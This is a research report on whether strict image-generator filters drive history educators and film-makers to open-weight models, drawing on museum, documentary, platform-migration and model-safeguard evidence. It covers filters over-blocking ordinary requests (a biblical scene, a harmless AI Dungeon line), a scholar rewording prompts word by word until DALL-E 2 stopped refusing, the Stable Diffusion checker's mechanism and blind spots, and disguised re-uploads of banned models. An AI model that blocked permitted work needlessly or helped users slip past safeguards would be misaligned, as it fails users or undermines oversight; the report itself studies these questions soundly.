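Other specialists are more open to the technology. In the same collection, Richardson-Walden argues that educators should encourage critical reflection instead of dictating which uses are appropriate, although she thinks AI would be most useful for sorting and analysing large datasets. In June 2025 the World Jewish Congress released a 23-second AI clip of Anne Frank writing at a desk. Yfat Barak-Cheney, who directs its technology institute, defends such work in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *AI Holocaust content is booming*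 (2026). She accepts that AI is a convenient tool for distorting the Holocaust but argues that organisations that avoid it will fall "way behind".

These disagreements matter for the displacement argument because each group would react differently to a refusal. An educator who agrees with Keck would probably not have asked for the image. Someone who shares Barak-Cheney's view might keep looking for a tool that works. Richardson-Walden found it somewhat difficult to make Holocaust images with commercial systems, but she was testing what they would do, so we can't infer from her difficulty where a frustrated teacher would go next.

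Museums also have to consider their visitors' views. *Νέα έρευνα*, a Greek-language news report from HuffPost Greece, describes an American Alliance of Museums survey in which only 9% of respondents accepted AI in exhibitions. Acceptance rose to 19% for brainstorming, provided that people still wrote the exhibition texts, and to 29% for writing emails. Another 43% wanted people to produce all of a museum's content. A curator who takes these numbers seriously might avoid generated pictures even if the filters allowed them.

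### The rules for documentaries

Documentary makers have a more permissive standard. Antell, Jenkins and Jen Petrucelli founded the Archival Producers Alliance after the episode with the invented photograph, and the group published *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* in 2024. The alliance welcomes many uses of the technology, including for stories that nobody recorded. Its guidelines exempt minor retouching and restoration, and focus on new material and on changes that could mislead an audience.

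The alliance stresses the value of primary sources, meaning recordings made at the time. If film-makers generate material instead, it suggests a temporary watermark so that nobody on the team mistakes the material for archive footage or other archive sources. It also recommends a cue sheet for each generated element, listing the prompts, the software version and its terms, the date, any reference material and where the element appears in the film. The alliance says film-makers should also tell the audience, for example through a caption, a special frame around the picture or a line of narration. It asks for extra care with realistic historical scenes that never took place.

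The September 2024 text appears to be the latest version. Jenkins said in the interview, which aired in April 2026, that the guidance still held up despite the changes in technology. The alliance has since produced another guide, but it deals with the work of archival producers. Keogan covers that guide in an article for the International Documentary Association.

The alliance can't enforce its advice, but it has some influence through other organisations. PBS, the American broadcaster, presents the initiative on its standards pages in *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*. The Sundance Institute and the International Documentary Association run a shared form that film-makers use to apply to many foundations for funding. Antell said that the form's new version has an addendum on AI and directs applicants to the guidelines.

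These rules don't forbid open-weight models. A documentary maker could find one easier to document, because a downloaded file stays the same while a company can update a hosted generator. A LoRA from an anonymous hobbyist would be harder to defend, since a lawyer would want to know whose pictures the hobbyist used to train it. The guidelines probably matter more at an earlier stage, because a film-maker who takes them seriously will look for a real photograph before opening any generator.

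### Who changed tools, and why?

In *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words* (2025), the medievalist and art historian Benjamin Zweig describes in detail how the image service NightCafe refused his request. He had asked for the "Massacre of the Innocents", the biblical story of King Herod ordering the killing of Bethlehem's male children. Medieval and early modern artists often painted the scene. The service returned a message that the prompt contained prohibited words.

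A few weeks earlier, Zweig had given OpenAI's DALL-E 2 the poet Prudentius's descriptions of biblical paintings, written around the year 400. The system rejected the one about the wise men visiting the infant Christ. Zweig changed the words one at a time to find the problem. DALL-E 2 drew the scene only after he had replaced "the virgin" with "Mary" and "breast" with "lap", and deleted "womb". He found the pictures vague and often ugly. DALL-E 2 also accepted "the crucifixion" as a prompt but rejected a plain description of a man nailed to a cross with a wound in his side.

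NightCafe was running Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model, so Zweig met one of his refusals on the kind of model that refused users supposedly escape to. NightCafe itself imposed the restriction. Zweig wrote that people could make violent images with Stable Diffusion, but he describes rewording his prompts and doesn't mention installing the model himself. His move from DALL-E 2 to NightCafe doesn't fit the definition of displacement either, because the only scene he reports trying on both services is a crucifixion, which both accepted.

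The experiments are also old: when Zweig wrote about DALL-E 2, its successor's integration with ChatGPT was still a promise.

Siddiqui used a service with several diffusion models for a different purpose, to show students how training data shapes pictures. His students run the same prompt through two models and compare the results side by side with a slider. Students often assume that bias only affects images of minorities, and the comparison helps to correct that. When he explored the models himself, he chose StableCog because it had a generous free tier. He took prompts from the service's gallery and added terms for a vector-graphics style. He chose the service for its cost and teaching value, and a looser filter on ChatGPT would not have changed that.

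*Synthetic Memories*, a project by the studio Domestic Data Streamers, is the clearest example of a move from hosted generators to an open-weight model. The team interviews people about their memories, turns the descriptions into prompts, and lets participants correct the pictures. The team started with DALL-E and Google's ImageFX, then switched to its own fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion, trained on carefully chosen datasets. It said it wanted to better capture the geographical, cultural and personal details of each memory.

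Refusals may also have played a part, since people's memories can include war and persecution. But the stated reason is enough to explain why the team left OpenAI's and Google's generators. A general-purpose generator may produce a roughly accurate Mediterranean kitchen without being able to show how kitchens looked in one neighbourhood in the 1950s. Training on local photographs addresses that problem, whereas a more permissive filter doesn't.

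A strict filter could obstruct a project like Exhibit A-i. The Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn spent more than 300 hours interviewing refugees whom Australia had detained offshore, and turned 32 witness statements into images. The firm's *Truth telling largest collection of offshore detention witness statements* calls the result a "photo-journalistic visual account". According to the project's entry on Love the Work, an archive of advertising awards, the government had banned cameras and journalists from the detention centres. Survivors worked with technicians to get details right, down to the colour of the tents.

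Many of the pictures are disturbing. ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories* reports 134 images, including a teenage boy with his mouth sewn shut, a razor blade in a blood-splattered sink and a body in flames. A filter for self-harm or graphic violence could plausibly block all three. The lawyers had a serious purpose. Their class action had collapsed after a court ruling in a similar case, and the firm would normally have archived the file and thrown it away after seven years, but Jennifer Kanis, who leads its social justice practice, said in a report carried by KRDO that this wouldn't have done justice to the people they had worked with.

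Exhibit A-i shows that some legitimate users want pictures that filters tend to block. It isn't clear which generator the team used or whether another had refused the scenes first, so we can't tell whether filters pushed the team to an open-weight model.

Film-makers have also used AI in ways that barely involve image prompts. Squire (2025), in *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance*, describes how a documentary maker named Watson used old audio clips and a commercial tool from ElevenLabs to recreate a participant's voice from before they transitioned. The participant was involved throughout. Ava DuVernay's documentary *14th*, about the constitutional amendment behind American birthright citizenship, uses AI to animate archive photographs. She says in Just Jared's *Ava DuVernay Defends Using AI in New ’14th’ Netflix Documentary* (2026) that ordinary post-production software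 already contains this technology, and that her team didn't fabricate a person.

Adding movement to an old portrait gives a text filter little to block. DuVernay still had to defend her choice, and the Archival Producers Alliance warns that turning a photograph into a moving picture can falsely suggest that a film camera was present. The pressure on her came from critics and professional norms. A count of documentary makers who "use AI" would include both her and Watson, although neither case involves asking a generator for a scene it might refuse.

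### What does it cost to switch?

To run a model at home after a refusal, a user needs a graphics card with enough memory to hold the model. *Local “AI” generated images* (Pham-Ba, 2024), a talk at the Swiss university EPFL, lists file sizes of 2 GB for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4.8 GB for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 15.3 GB for the Large version. The first Flux models need 16 GB even in a compressed format. A card with 8 GB could therefore run the Medium version but would struggle with the Large one.

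Users can shrink a model through quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the space the parameters take up, usually with some loss of quality. Pham-Ba also notes that the software supports Nvidia cards better than others. *Generating Synthetic Images Using Stable Diffusion and Prompts*, part of a teaching handbook, names the need for powerful hardware as the only major obstacle to running Stable Diffusion locally. Even the small Flux models mentioned earlier need a consumer graphics card, and many school laptops have no separate card.

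The user also has to learn the software. A hosted generator offers a text box, while local programs have more settings. Pham-Ba demonstrates two popular ones, AUTOMATIC1111's web interface and ComfyUI, which let the user set the number of denoising steps, the method of removing noise, the random starting point and how closely the picture follows the prompt. The user can also write a negative prompt listing what shouldn't appear. For example, a teacher who wants a street in 1938 might list modern cars.

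At each step, the program estimates the noise once with the prompt (*p*) and once with the negative prompt (*n*), then uses *n* + *s*(*p* − *n*), where *s* is the guidance scale. When *s* is 1, the two *n* terms cancel and the negative prompt has no effect. Higher values push the picture towards what the teacher asked for and away from the cars. This isn't very hard, but a teacher preparing tomorrow's lesson will usually find it quicker to reword her request.

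An institution's IT rules can also keep staff away from hosted generators. Abigail Potter of the Library of Congress writes in the collection by Lee and colleagues that many AI tools are not approved for networked IT systems because they don't comply with security rules and privacy laws. She adds that the public uses these same tools widely. A museum that bans ChatGPT but lets a technician run a model on an isolated computer would have moved to open weights for privacy reasons. A survey that covered only which tools people use would not distinguish this from a move caused by image filters.

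For documentary makers, insurance may matter as much as hardware. Distributors commonly expect a film to have errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims such as copyright infringement and defamation. The Archival Producers Alliance warns that generative AI can expose a production to risks that its policy doesn't cover, and recommends setting aside enough time and money for a thorough legal review. Hosted and open-weight models both raise this problem. The extra burden of an open-weight model grows with the number of parts the film-maker has to account for, so a well-known base model adds less than the same kind of model combined with three hobbyists' LoRAs.

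Third-party hosts spare users much of the technical work of running an open-weight model. Pham-Ba lists two model-sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, that also offer free generation. But a host may add its own filter, as NightCafe did, so people who turn to a free host may be refused again. Running the model themselves would avoid a host's filter, but it takes the most equipment and skill.

Some groups can meet these demands more easily than others. Domestic Data Streamers could train its own models, and Maurice Blackburn could bring in technicians. A production company may have similar resources for a large film, but a teacher with a school laptop and a free evening has far less. If strict filters push people to open-weight models at all, the move is probably more common among well-equipped documentary and memory projects than among classroom teachers.

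### Would downloads reveal historical work?

Civitai's prompts and download counts would be useful for finding out which historical subjects people want to draw, and perhaps how interest changes after a hosted service tightens its rules. They are much less useful for finding out why people want those images, and so for identifying historians whom a hosted service has refused. A LoRA that imitates 1930s street photography could serve a teacher, a novelist, a game designer or somebody making fake photographs.

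Download counts also don't show whether someone never opened the file or made thousands of pictures with it. Prompts that people run on their own computers leave no public record, so a teacher who moved to a local model for a sensitive subject might not appear in the data. The users who do appear include people who wanted a particular drawing style, prefer free software on principle, or didn't want to pay.

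Forum posts give more information about motives, but the people who post are unlikely to be typical, because someone who solves the problem by rewording a prompt or finding an archive photograph has little reason to write about it.

### A study that could settle the question

A good study would use schools, museums and professional associations to recruit history teachers, museum educators and documentary makers who had tried to generate a picture of the past in the previous year. Recruiting from Stable Diffusion forums would fill the sample with people who had already switched to open-weight models, and using complaint threads would fill it with people who had met unusually many refusals.

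The participants would bring real requests from their own work, and researchers would discard any that a provider could reasonably forbid. They would then randomly assign each participant to one of two versions of the same hosted generator, one with a strict filter and one that accepts legitimate historical requests. Participants would know beforehand that the filters varied, but not which version they had. Both groups could still use any other tool or source.

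For three months, participants would keep a short log of every picture they wanted. They would record whether they got it from the study's generator with their original prompt, by rewording the prompt, or from another hosted generator, an open-weight model, an archive or an illustrator, or whether they gave up. Researchers would distinguish open-weight models run on the participant's own computer from those run on somebody else's server, and note whether the host had a filter. They would also ask the reason for each change when it happened, since people may later blame a refusal for a decision that was mostly about cost.

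The main result would be the difference between the two groups in the share of participants who made at least one requested picture with an open-weight model. If 5% did so under the strict filter and 2% under the permissive one, the strict filter would account for three percentage points, and the other two would represent people who would have used an open-weight model anyway. Researchers would need about 585 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the shares were 10% and 2%, they would need about 135 in each group.

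Recruiting nearly 1,200 historical users would be expensive, so researchers might prefer to compare behaviour before and after a provider changes its rules. But when OpenAI loosened its rules in March 2025, it also released a new image generator, so either change could have caused any later fall in the use of open-weight models. A provider could avoid this problem by changing only the filter, introducing the change for randomly chosen accounts first, and surveying historical users in both groups about the other tools they used. The provider could see from its logs who had stopped requesting images, but it would need the survey to learn whether they had switched to Stable Diffusion, turned to an archive or given up.

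## Where did users go when other services tightened their rules?

Without direct data on what history teachers and documentary makers do when an image filter refuses their requests, the best guide is how users of other services reacted when the rules suddenly became stricter. The strongest data come from banned Reddit communities and adult websites. A text game and a site for sharing image models are closer to the subject, but the data on them are weaker.

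### How many people follow a banned community?

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studies two Reddit communities that moved to new websites. r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting, and it banned that community four months later. Leaders of both groups had already discussed leaving and directed members to incels.co and thedonald.win.

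The researchers collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each measure. They modelled each daily count, such as the number of active users, as a straight line *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the number of days since the measure. They allowed the line to jump by *α* and change slope after the measure. They left out the 15 days on either side of each measure, when a rush of new registrations would have distorted the figures.

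At the break, daily active users fell from about 7,590 to 2,820 for The_Donald, a drop of 63%, and from 960 to 183 for Incels, a drop of 81%. Daily posts fell by a little over half in both communities. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead express the drops as percentages of the average before the measure, which gives 65% for users of The_Donald and 116% for users of Incels. The second figure exceeds 100% because Incels was growing quickly and was already well above its earlier average when Reddit banned it.

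Matching usernames gives a rough estimate of how many people moved. Of the 80,002 people who posted in r/The_Donald during the study period, 8,651 (11%) appeared on the new site under the same name. For Incels, it was 286 out of 18,088 (2%). These are minimums, because some people will have changed their names. The maximums, which assume that every account on the new sites belonged to a former Reddit poster, are 48% and 13%. So most of the Reddit posters didn't post on the new sites, even though both groups had organised the move. Some went elsewhere, such as to r/Braincels, another Reddit community.

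The average user posted much more on the new sites than on Reddit, with posts per person rising from 37 to 73 for The_Donald and from 20 to 181 for Incels. But the people whom the researchers could match by username posted less after moving. They had already been heavy users on Reddit, averaging 127 posts for The_Donald and 320 for Incels. Their posting typically fell by 43% for The_Donald and 31% for Incels, and the most active quarter of each group cut theirs by about 75%.

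Among matched users of The_Donald, the share of posts that an automated classifier rated as highly toxic rose by about a third. For Incels, the share rose by 10%, which was not statistically significant.

### Where does blocked demand go?

Age-verification laws for adult websites are more like an image filter than community bans are. They block one provider's content but leave similar content available elsewhere, whereas a ban removes a meeting place. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and many other states followed. Pornhub, the largest site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked all visitors in nearly every other state with such a law. XVideos, a rival based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

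Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the response to age-verification laws with Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is relative to its own peak. To estimate what would have happened without the laws, they used a generalised version of a method called synthetic control. The simplest version compares a state that has a law with a weighted average of states that don't, with the weights chosen to match the first state's earlier searches as closely as possible. The generalised version can handle many states whose laws started on different dates.

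Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51% compared with this estimate, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%, and searches for "porn" by 4.3%. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and checked the results against 3,200 estimates from different modelling choices.

These percentages refer to different starting levels, so they don't show that half of Pornhub's visitors left and nearly all of them went to XVideos. If people had initially made 1,000 searches for Pornhub and 500 for XVideos, Pornhub searches would have fallen by 510 and XVideos searches would have risen by about 240. Searching for a VPN also doesn't prove that someone used one. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), the journal version of the study by Lang and colleagues, says that total consumption probably fell.

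Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, had data that could show what share of users went where. They used a commercial panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose devices record which sites they visit and for how long. The panel uses the owner's registered location for each device, so a VPN doesn't hide it. They compared changes in browsing when Pornhub shut down in a state with changes over the same weeks in states where it was still available.

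About half the time that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites was on sites that never restricted access. Of the time they had spent on sites that did, people continued to spend 59% there, moved 21% to unrestricted sites and stopped spending 21% on any of these sites.

Nearly all the time that users moved went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already among the three largest sites. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to the more than 200,000 smaller adult sites in the panel. This bears on critics' expectation that strict rules will drive people to the least regulated parts of the internet.

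The 59% is partly an inference, because Brown and colleagues couldn't see whether someone was using a VPN and assumed that almost all the remaining time on restricted sites depended on one. Their data also leave out private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most visits to adult sites come from phones. The results are shares of time, not of people, so a few heavy users could account for much of the movement.

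### Does crime simply move elsewhere?

Criminologists have long studied displacement. If a car park installs cameras, for example, thieves may move to the one next door. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that, like cameras, try to prevent crime by changing the setting where it happens. The evaluations contained 574 observations that could reveal an effect beyond the target. Crime seemed to have moved in 26% of these. In 27%, crime also fell somewhere the measure hadn't targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefit.

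The 26% is a share of observations, not of prevented crimes. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the numbers are a general guide. In the thirteen studies that allowed a comparison of sizes, when crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction at the target. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly concluded in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* that when policing concentrates on small areas, displacement is "far from inevitable" and diffusion seems more likely.

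Something like diffusion could happen with image generators too. A teacher who gets a refusal from ChatGPT may assume that every generator would refuse, and stop asking any of them. Homes beyond the reach of security cameras benefit when burglars overestimate that reach, but a teacher who makes the same mistake about a filter may give up on a picture that another hosted service would have made. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

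### A text game and a model-sharing site

AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types, came out in late 2019. It had more than a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Its developer, Latitude, relied on OpenAI's models. In early 2021 Latitude learned that some players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children, and in April it introduced a filter against sexual content involving minors.

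The filter also caught harmless text. TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* gives the example of a player who typed "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". Players had thought their stories were private, and were also angry that moderators could read flagged ones. The game's rating in Google's app store dropped to 2.6 from a high of 4.8. Latitude later wrote in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that its decisions had hurt many players and broken their trust.

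Dissatisfied players could go to NovelAI or HoloAI, two rival services, or to KoboldAI, an open-source program they could run themselves. Some people said at the time that most players had moved to these alternatives, but there is no reliable count. A falling rating doesn't show how many left, since people can give one star and keep playing. Even a reliable count wouldn't isolate the effect of over-blocking, because the loss of privacy also gave players a reason to leave.

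In August 2021, Latitude stopped blocking requests that triggered OpenAI's filter and sent them to its own models instead, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021). Players could continue the same game under Latitude's narrower rules. A survey asking players which service they used would have missed this change of model because they were still using the same service.

Civitai's case concerns model files more than users. In May 2025 the model-sharing site banned image models and LoRAs designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models, nearly all depicting female celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities.

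Civitai had announced the change in advance, so users had time to save copies. By July, a reporter using the Zurich researchers' list had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). After two months, that one host had about a tenth of the deleted models, and users were still uploading more. A group with hundreds of members organised the uploads on the chat service Discord. They gave the files dull names such as "Test model" and built a website where people could look up a deleted model's new address.

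A few hundred people were enough to keep thousands of models available to anyone who knew where to look. There are no figures on how many people downloaded the copies, so we don't know what share of Civitai's users moved. The case also differs from the one critics have in mind, because these users already had open-weight models and were moving between hosts. We can't infer from it how readily someone leaves ChatGPT for Stable Diffusion.

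A year later, the group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nude pictures without the user having to bypass a safeguard, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The test confirms that such tools were easy to find, but it doesn't trace them to Civitai. The models that reappeared in 2025 included two of Vladimir Putin, which a satirist or documentary maker might conceivably want.

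### Users who stay when switching would pay

All these users had lost something they were used to, but other people have a good reason to switch and still don't. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to hundreds of language models. Some are closed, meaning only the maker and its partners can run them, and others have open weights.

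Between May and September 2025, open models handled about 21% of the text on the platform and brought in 4% of the revenue. They cost roughly a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions. Some open models scored higher than closed ones and still cost less. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on that test and cost $0.18 per million tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, but people used it far more.

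Nagle and Yue then used a regression to compare models with similar prices and test scores. In most versions, open models had 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. They caution that this is a correlation. Developers may have valued things the data don't include, such as reliability, a trusted brand or a supplier outside China. The researchers also estimated that average prices would have fallen by about 70% if everyone on a closed model had switched to an open one that was both better and cheaper, where one existed.

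OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, because a developer can change models without signing up with a new company. If habit and trust kept people on closed models there, they should matter at least as much to a teacher who would have to install software. But Nagle and Yue left out image generation, fine-tunes, chatbots and models that people run on their own machines, and those cover nearly everything a history teacher or documentary maker would do. Their result supports the general point that people are slow to switch models, but it doesn't measure how often people switch image tools.

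Developers seem to have been slow to move to open-weight models in 2025 and much quicker afterwards. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the software industry, reported in June 2026 that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter text he could classify as coming from an open or closed model. His method may differ from Nagle and Yue's, and a few heavy customers could account for much of the change, but a rise from about a fifth to more than two-thirds in a year is too large to ignore. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models and reported that open ones cost 90% less than closed ones of the same ability.

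No filter was needed for that, and better quality and lower prices could draw historical users to open-weight image models in the same way.

### Who has a reason to move?

The groups in these cases wanted different things from what a history teacher would want. The studies mostly recorded what people did, not why, so the descriptions of their motives below are partly a matter of judgement.

| Group | What they wanted | How often | Easiest substitute |
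|---|---|---|---|
| Banned Reddit communities | Company and an audience | Daily, for the keenest | A new site with the same leaders |
| Visitors to adult sites | Private entertainment | Habitually | A VPN or a similar free site |
| AI Dungeon players | To continue their own stories | In repeated sessions | Another story generator |
| People who saved Civitai's models | Particular files, many of them for sexual images | Thousands of files over months | Another host |
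| Developers on OpenRouter | A capable text model | Continuously | Another model on the same platform |
| A history teacher | A picture for a lesson | Occasionally | A reworded prompt or an archive photograph |
| A documentary maker | Many matching scenes | Repeatedly, over months | Archive material or an illustrator |

Most of the first five groups repeatedly wanted the restricted content itself, which an archive or an illustrator couldn't have supplied. A history teacher wants her pupils to understand an event, and a generated image is one way to help them. She could instead use a photograph of the street where it happened, a map or a survivor's account, and the lesson might be better for it.

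The largest organised groups that moved also had leaders. Moderators of r/The_Donald set up their backup site months ahead and kept notices about it at the top of the page. The Civitai group shared software for uploading models in batches. A teacher whose request is refused usually has no group to help them move. That could change if a teachers' association or a popular blog published simple instructions for running an open-weight model, but nothing similar to the Reddit campaigns seems to exist for history teaching.

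Reddit closed a whole community and Pornhub blocked whole states, but an image filter normally refuses only some requests. The teacher can keep using the same service for images of her medieval market, so she has less reason to leave. AI Dungeon is the closest match because its filter also interrupted people at unpredictable moments. The filter provoked a lot of anger, but AI Dungeon is one of the two cases with no count of how many users left.

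The choice of cases probably also exaggerates migration. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues picked communities whose leaders had backed a move to a public website, partly because researchers can study such moves. Journalists wrote about the Civitai models because they reappeared. Researchers and journalists have much less to write about when users respond to a new rule by doing something else instead of migrating.

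### What carries over to teachers and film-makers

We can be moderately confident that only a small minority of teachers whose image requests are refused move to open-weight models. On the adult sites, demand was strong and the alternatives were free, yet only about a fifth of the affected time went to competitors, which were large and familiar. The equivalent for a teacher is another well-known hosted generator. She would need a stronger motive to install a model than those visitors needed to open a different website, so we would be surprised if as many as one in five refused teachers moved to open-weight models.

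That comparison is imperfect because Stable Diffusion and Flux are fairly well known, and a teacher could use either on a company's website without noticing that it is open-weight. If such a site appeared near the top of her search results, it would be more like XVideos than like one of the 200,000 smaller sites.

By far the most common response to the age-verification laws was to find a way to keep using the same service, such as a VPN. The closest equivalent for a teacher facing an image filter is to reword the prompt. Rewording is probably common too, but it should work less often than a VPN because it can change the resulting image.

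Teachers may give up on more than a fifth of their refused requests. When adult sites were restricted, a fifth of the time users had spent on them did not move to other sites, and teachers' demand is weaker than those users' demand. This is a low-confidence guess, because browsing hours are a poor guide to individual requests.

The finding about heavy users probably carries over best to image generators, which may be because switching takes time to pay off. Suppose it takes ten hours to set up an open-weight model and learn to use it, and half an hour to work around each refusal on a hosted generator. Switching then saves time only after 20 refusals. A teacher making one slide will never reach 20, but a documentary team that needs 60 scenes of a massacre might do so in a week. The people who switch are therefore likely to be those who make the largest number of sensitive images, so a small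 share of users could account for a much larger share of the images.

The rise in toxicity among The_Donald's users isn't useful evidence about teachers who switch to open-weight models. Those users moved as a group to a site without Reddit's moderators and wrote for each other, whereas a teacher who downloads a model isn't joining a movement. The Reddit data also don't cover what she might come across while looking for a model.

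Civitai's experience very likely applies to models that draw extremist symbols accurately, because a host that removes its own copy can't remove the copies people already have. It is much less certain that anyone would bother to preserve a LoRA of 1930s street photography, since the Civitai group put in months of work for models they badly wanted.

Documentary makers resemble the heavy users who moved because they need many images, but unlike those users they can sometimes turn to archive material or an illustrator. They probably move at a higher rate than teachers, though none of these studies can show how much higher.

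## What safeguards and what accuracy do open-weight image models offer?

Most of the safeguards that developers describe for open-weight image models target sexual material, so a teacher or film-maker who switches to one should rarely be blocked from generating a picture of a massacre or a swastika. The pictures may be inaccurate, because tests of both open-weight and hosted generators have found many historical errors.

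### Which models lead in late 2026?

Several open-weight models could be considered the best, but most of the evidence comes from their own developers. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced the newest of them on 15 October. In the company's internal tests, the new model ranked ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 and Krea 2, a larger model from Krea. It also rated 91 Elo points above the earlier FLUX.2 klein 9B. Under the standard Elo formula, it would win about 63% of direct comparisons with that earlier model (1/(1 + 10^(−91/400)) ≈ 0.63).

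Alibaba's own benchmark put Qwen-Image 2.1 slightly ahead of Google's hosted Nano Banana 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. On the AI Arena leaderboard, Google's model led with 1260 points to Qwen's 1228. That leaderboard is not an independent check either, because Alibaba runs it, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy*.

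At its release, Ideogram 4.0 ranked first among open-weight models on another leaderboard, DesignArena, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*. Its successor, version 4.5, is closed.

These rankings measure general quality, so a high rank is weak evidence that a model can accurately depict a German street in 1938. Most of the research on history and safety covers older models, especially Stable Diffusion, which Black Forest Labs doesn't name among its rivals.

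### What do the developers protect against?

*Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), from Black Forest Labs, gives the fullest account of these safeguards. The company removes known child sexual abuse material and several categories of nudity and pornography from its training data, then trains the model further to suppress sexual abuse imagery and fake intimate pictures of real people. Both measures still apply after the model is downloaded. A comparison of the company's servers with its small FLUX.2 klein 4B model shows that most of the other safeguards depend on where the model runs.

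| Safeguard | On the company's servers | In the downloaded 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual material removed from training data | Yes | Yes |
| Training against sexual abuse and fake intimate imagery | Yes | Yes |
| Filter for sexual content | Yes | Supplied, but optional |
| Filter for hate, violence and gore | Yes | None named |
| Signed record of the picture's origin | Yes | Only if the user adds it |
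| Monitoring for misuse | Of activity on the service | Only of what users share publicly |

A teacher who switches from the hosted version of Flux to the downloaded one therefore avoids the filters most likely to have blocked her atrocity scene. The downloaded model still has some safeguards, but almost none that cover the subjects she cares about.

Documentation for the other models is less detailed on safeguards. Black Forest Labs' (2026) training-data summary for the FLUX 3 family mentions "safety filtering" before training. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, which assesses Stability AI's product as it stood around 2023, describes a July 2023 update meant to prevent some of the most objectionable content. It adds that anyone could remove the protections or keep using an older version. Alibaba's new restriction on Qwen-Image 2.1 concerns commercial resale, so it protects the company's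 business rather than viewers.

### What do the licences require?

Downloading a model usually means accepting a licence, although the developer can't see whether users obey it on their own computers. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers the 9B version of FLUX.2 klein, requires users either to run filters for "unlawful or infringing content" or to review pictures before distributing them. A picture of the dead after a battle is lawful in most places, so these terms allow plenty of historical work. A teacher who checks her picture for such content before showing it to the class seems to meet the review condition.

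The teacher may have more trouble with the definition of non-commercial use. It covers personal study and hobby projects only if they are unconnected to the user's "employment responsibilities", and preparing lessons is part of her job. Charities may use the model for charitable purposes, which could help some museums. The smaller 4B version avoids the problem because it has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Black Forest Labs encourages people who use that version to run filters but doesn't require it.

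A production company that wants the more restricted models needs a paid licence, and Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require those customers to maintain filters. Ideogram also charges for commercial use. Krea's community licence counts abuse detection, user reporting and human review as content filters, along with software that blocks prompts or pictures. A film-maker's lawyer would have to read the licence for each model the film-maker uses.

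### How the Stable Diffusion checker works

The best-known safeguard for a downloaded model is the safety checker that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion. It scans only the finished picture, not the prompt.

1. A neural network called CLIP converts the picture into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give similar embeddings to pictures and words with similar meanings.
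2. The checker compares the picture's embedding *u* with the stored embedding *c* of each of 17 forbidden concepts. It uses cosine similarity, (*u* · *c*) / (|*u*| |*c*|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
3. Each concept has its own threshold. If the picture's similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold, the program replaces the picture with a black one.

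Three extra concepts concern children. If a picture resembles one of them, the checker applies slightly lower thresholds to the other 17.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checker blocks any image whose similarity to nudity is above 0.20. It would block a nude portrait that scores 0.23 but pass a street hung with swastikas, which might score 0.08. The street scene would pass however strongly it evoked Nazism, because Nazism is not one of the concepts the checker compares images with. The developers released those concepts only as embeddings, but researchers later matched them with words and found mainly terms for nudity and sex, and none for violence.

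The checker can still block accurate historical images. Perpetrators of the Holocaust forced many victims to undress before killing them, and an accurate picture of that could trigger the nudity threshold, although the checker would allow a picture of clothed people being shot.

### Rules on sharing sites and other people's servers

Sites that host fine-tunes restrict what people may upload. Civitai, for example, banned models of real people in 2025, and such a rule could also keep a documentary maker from finding a LoRA of a historical politician.

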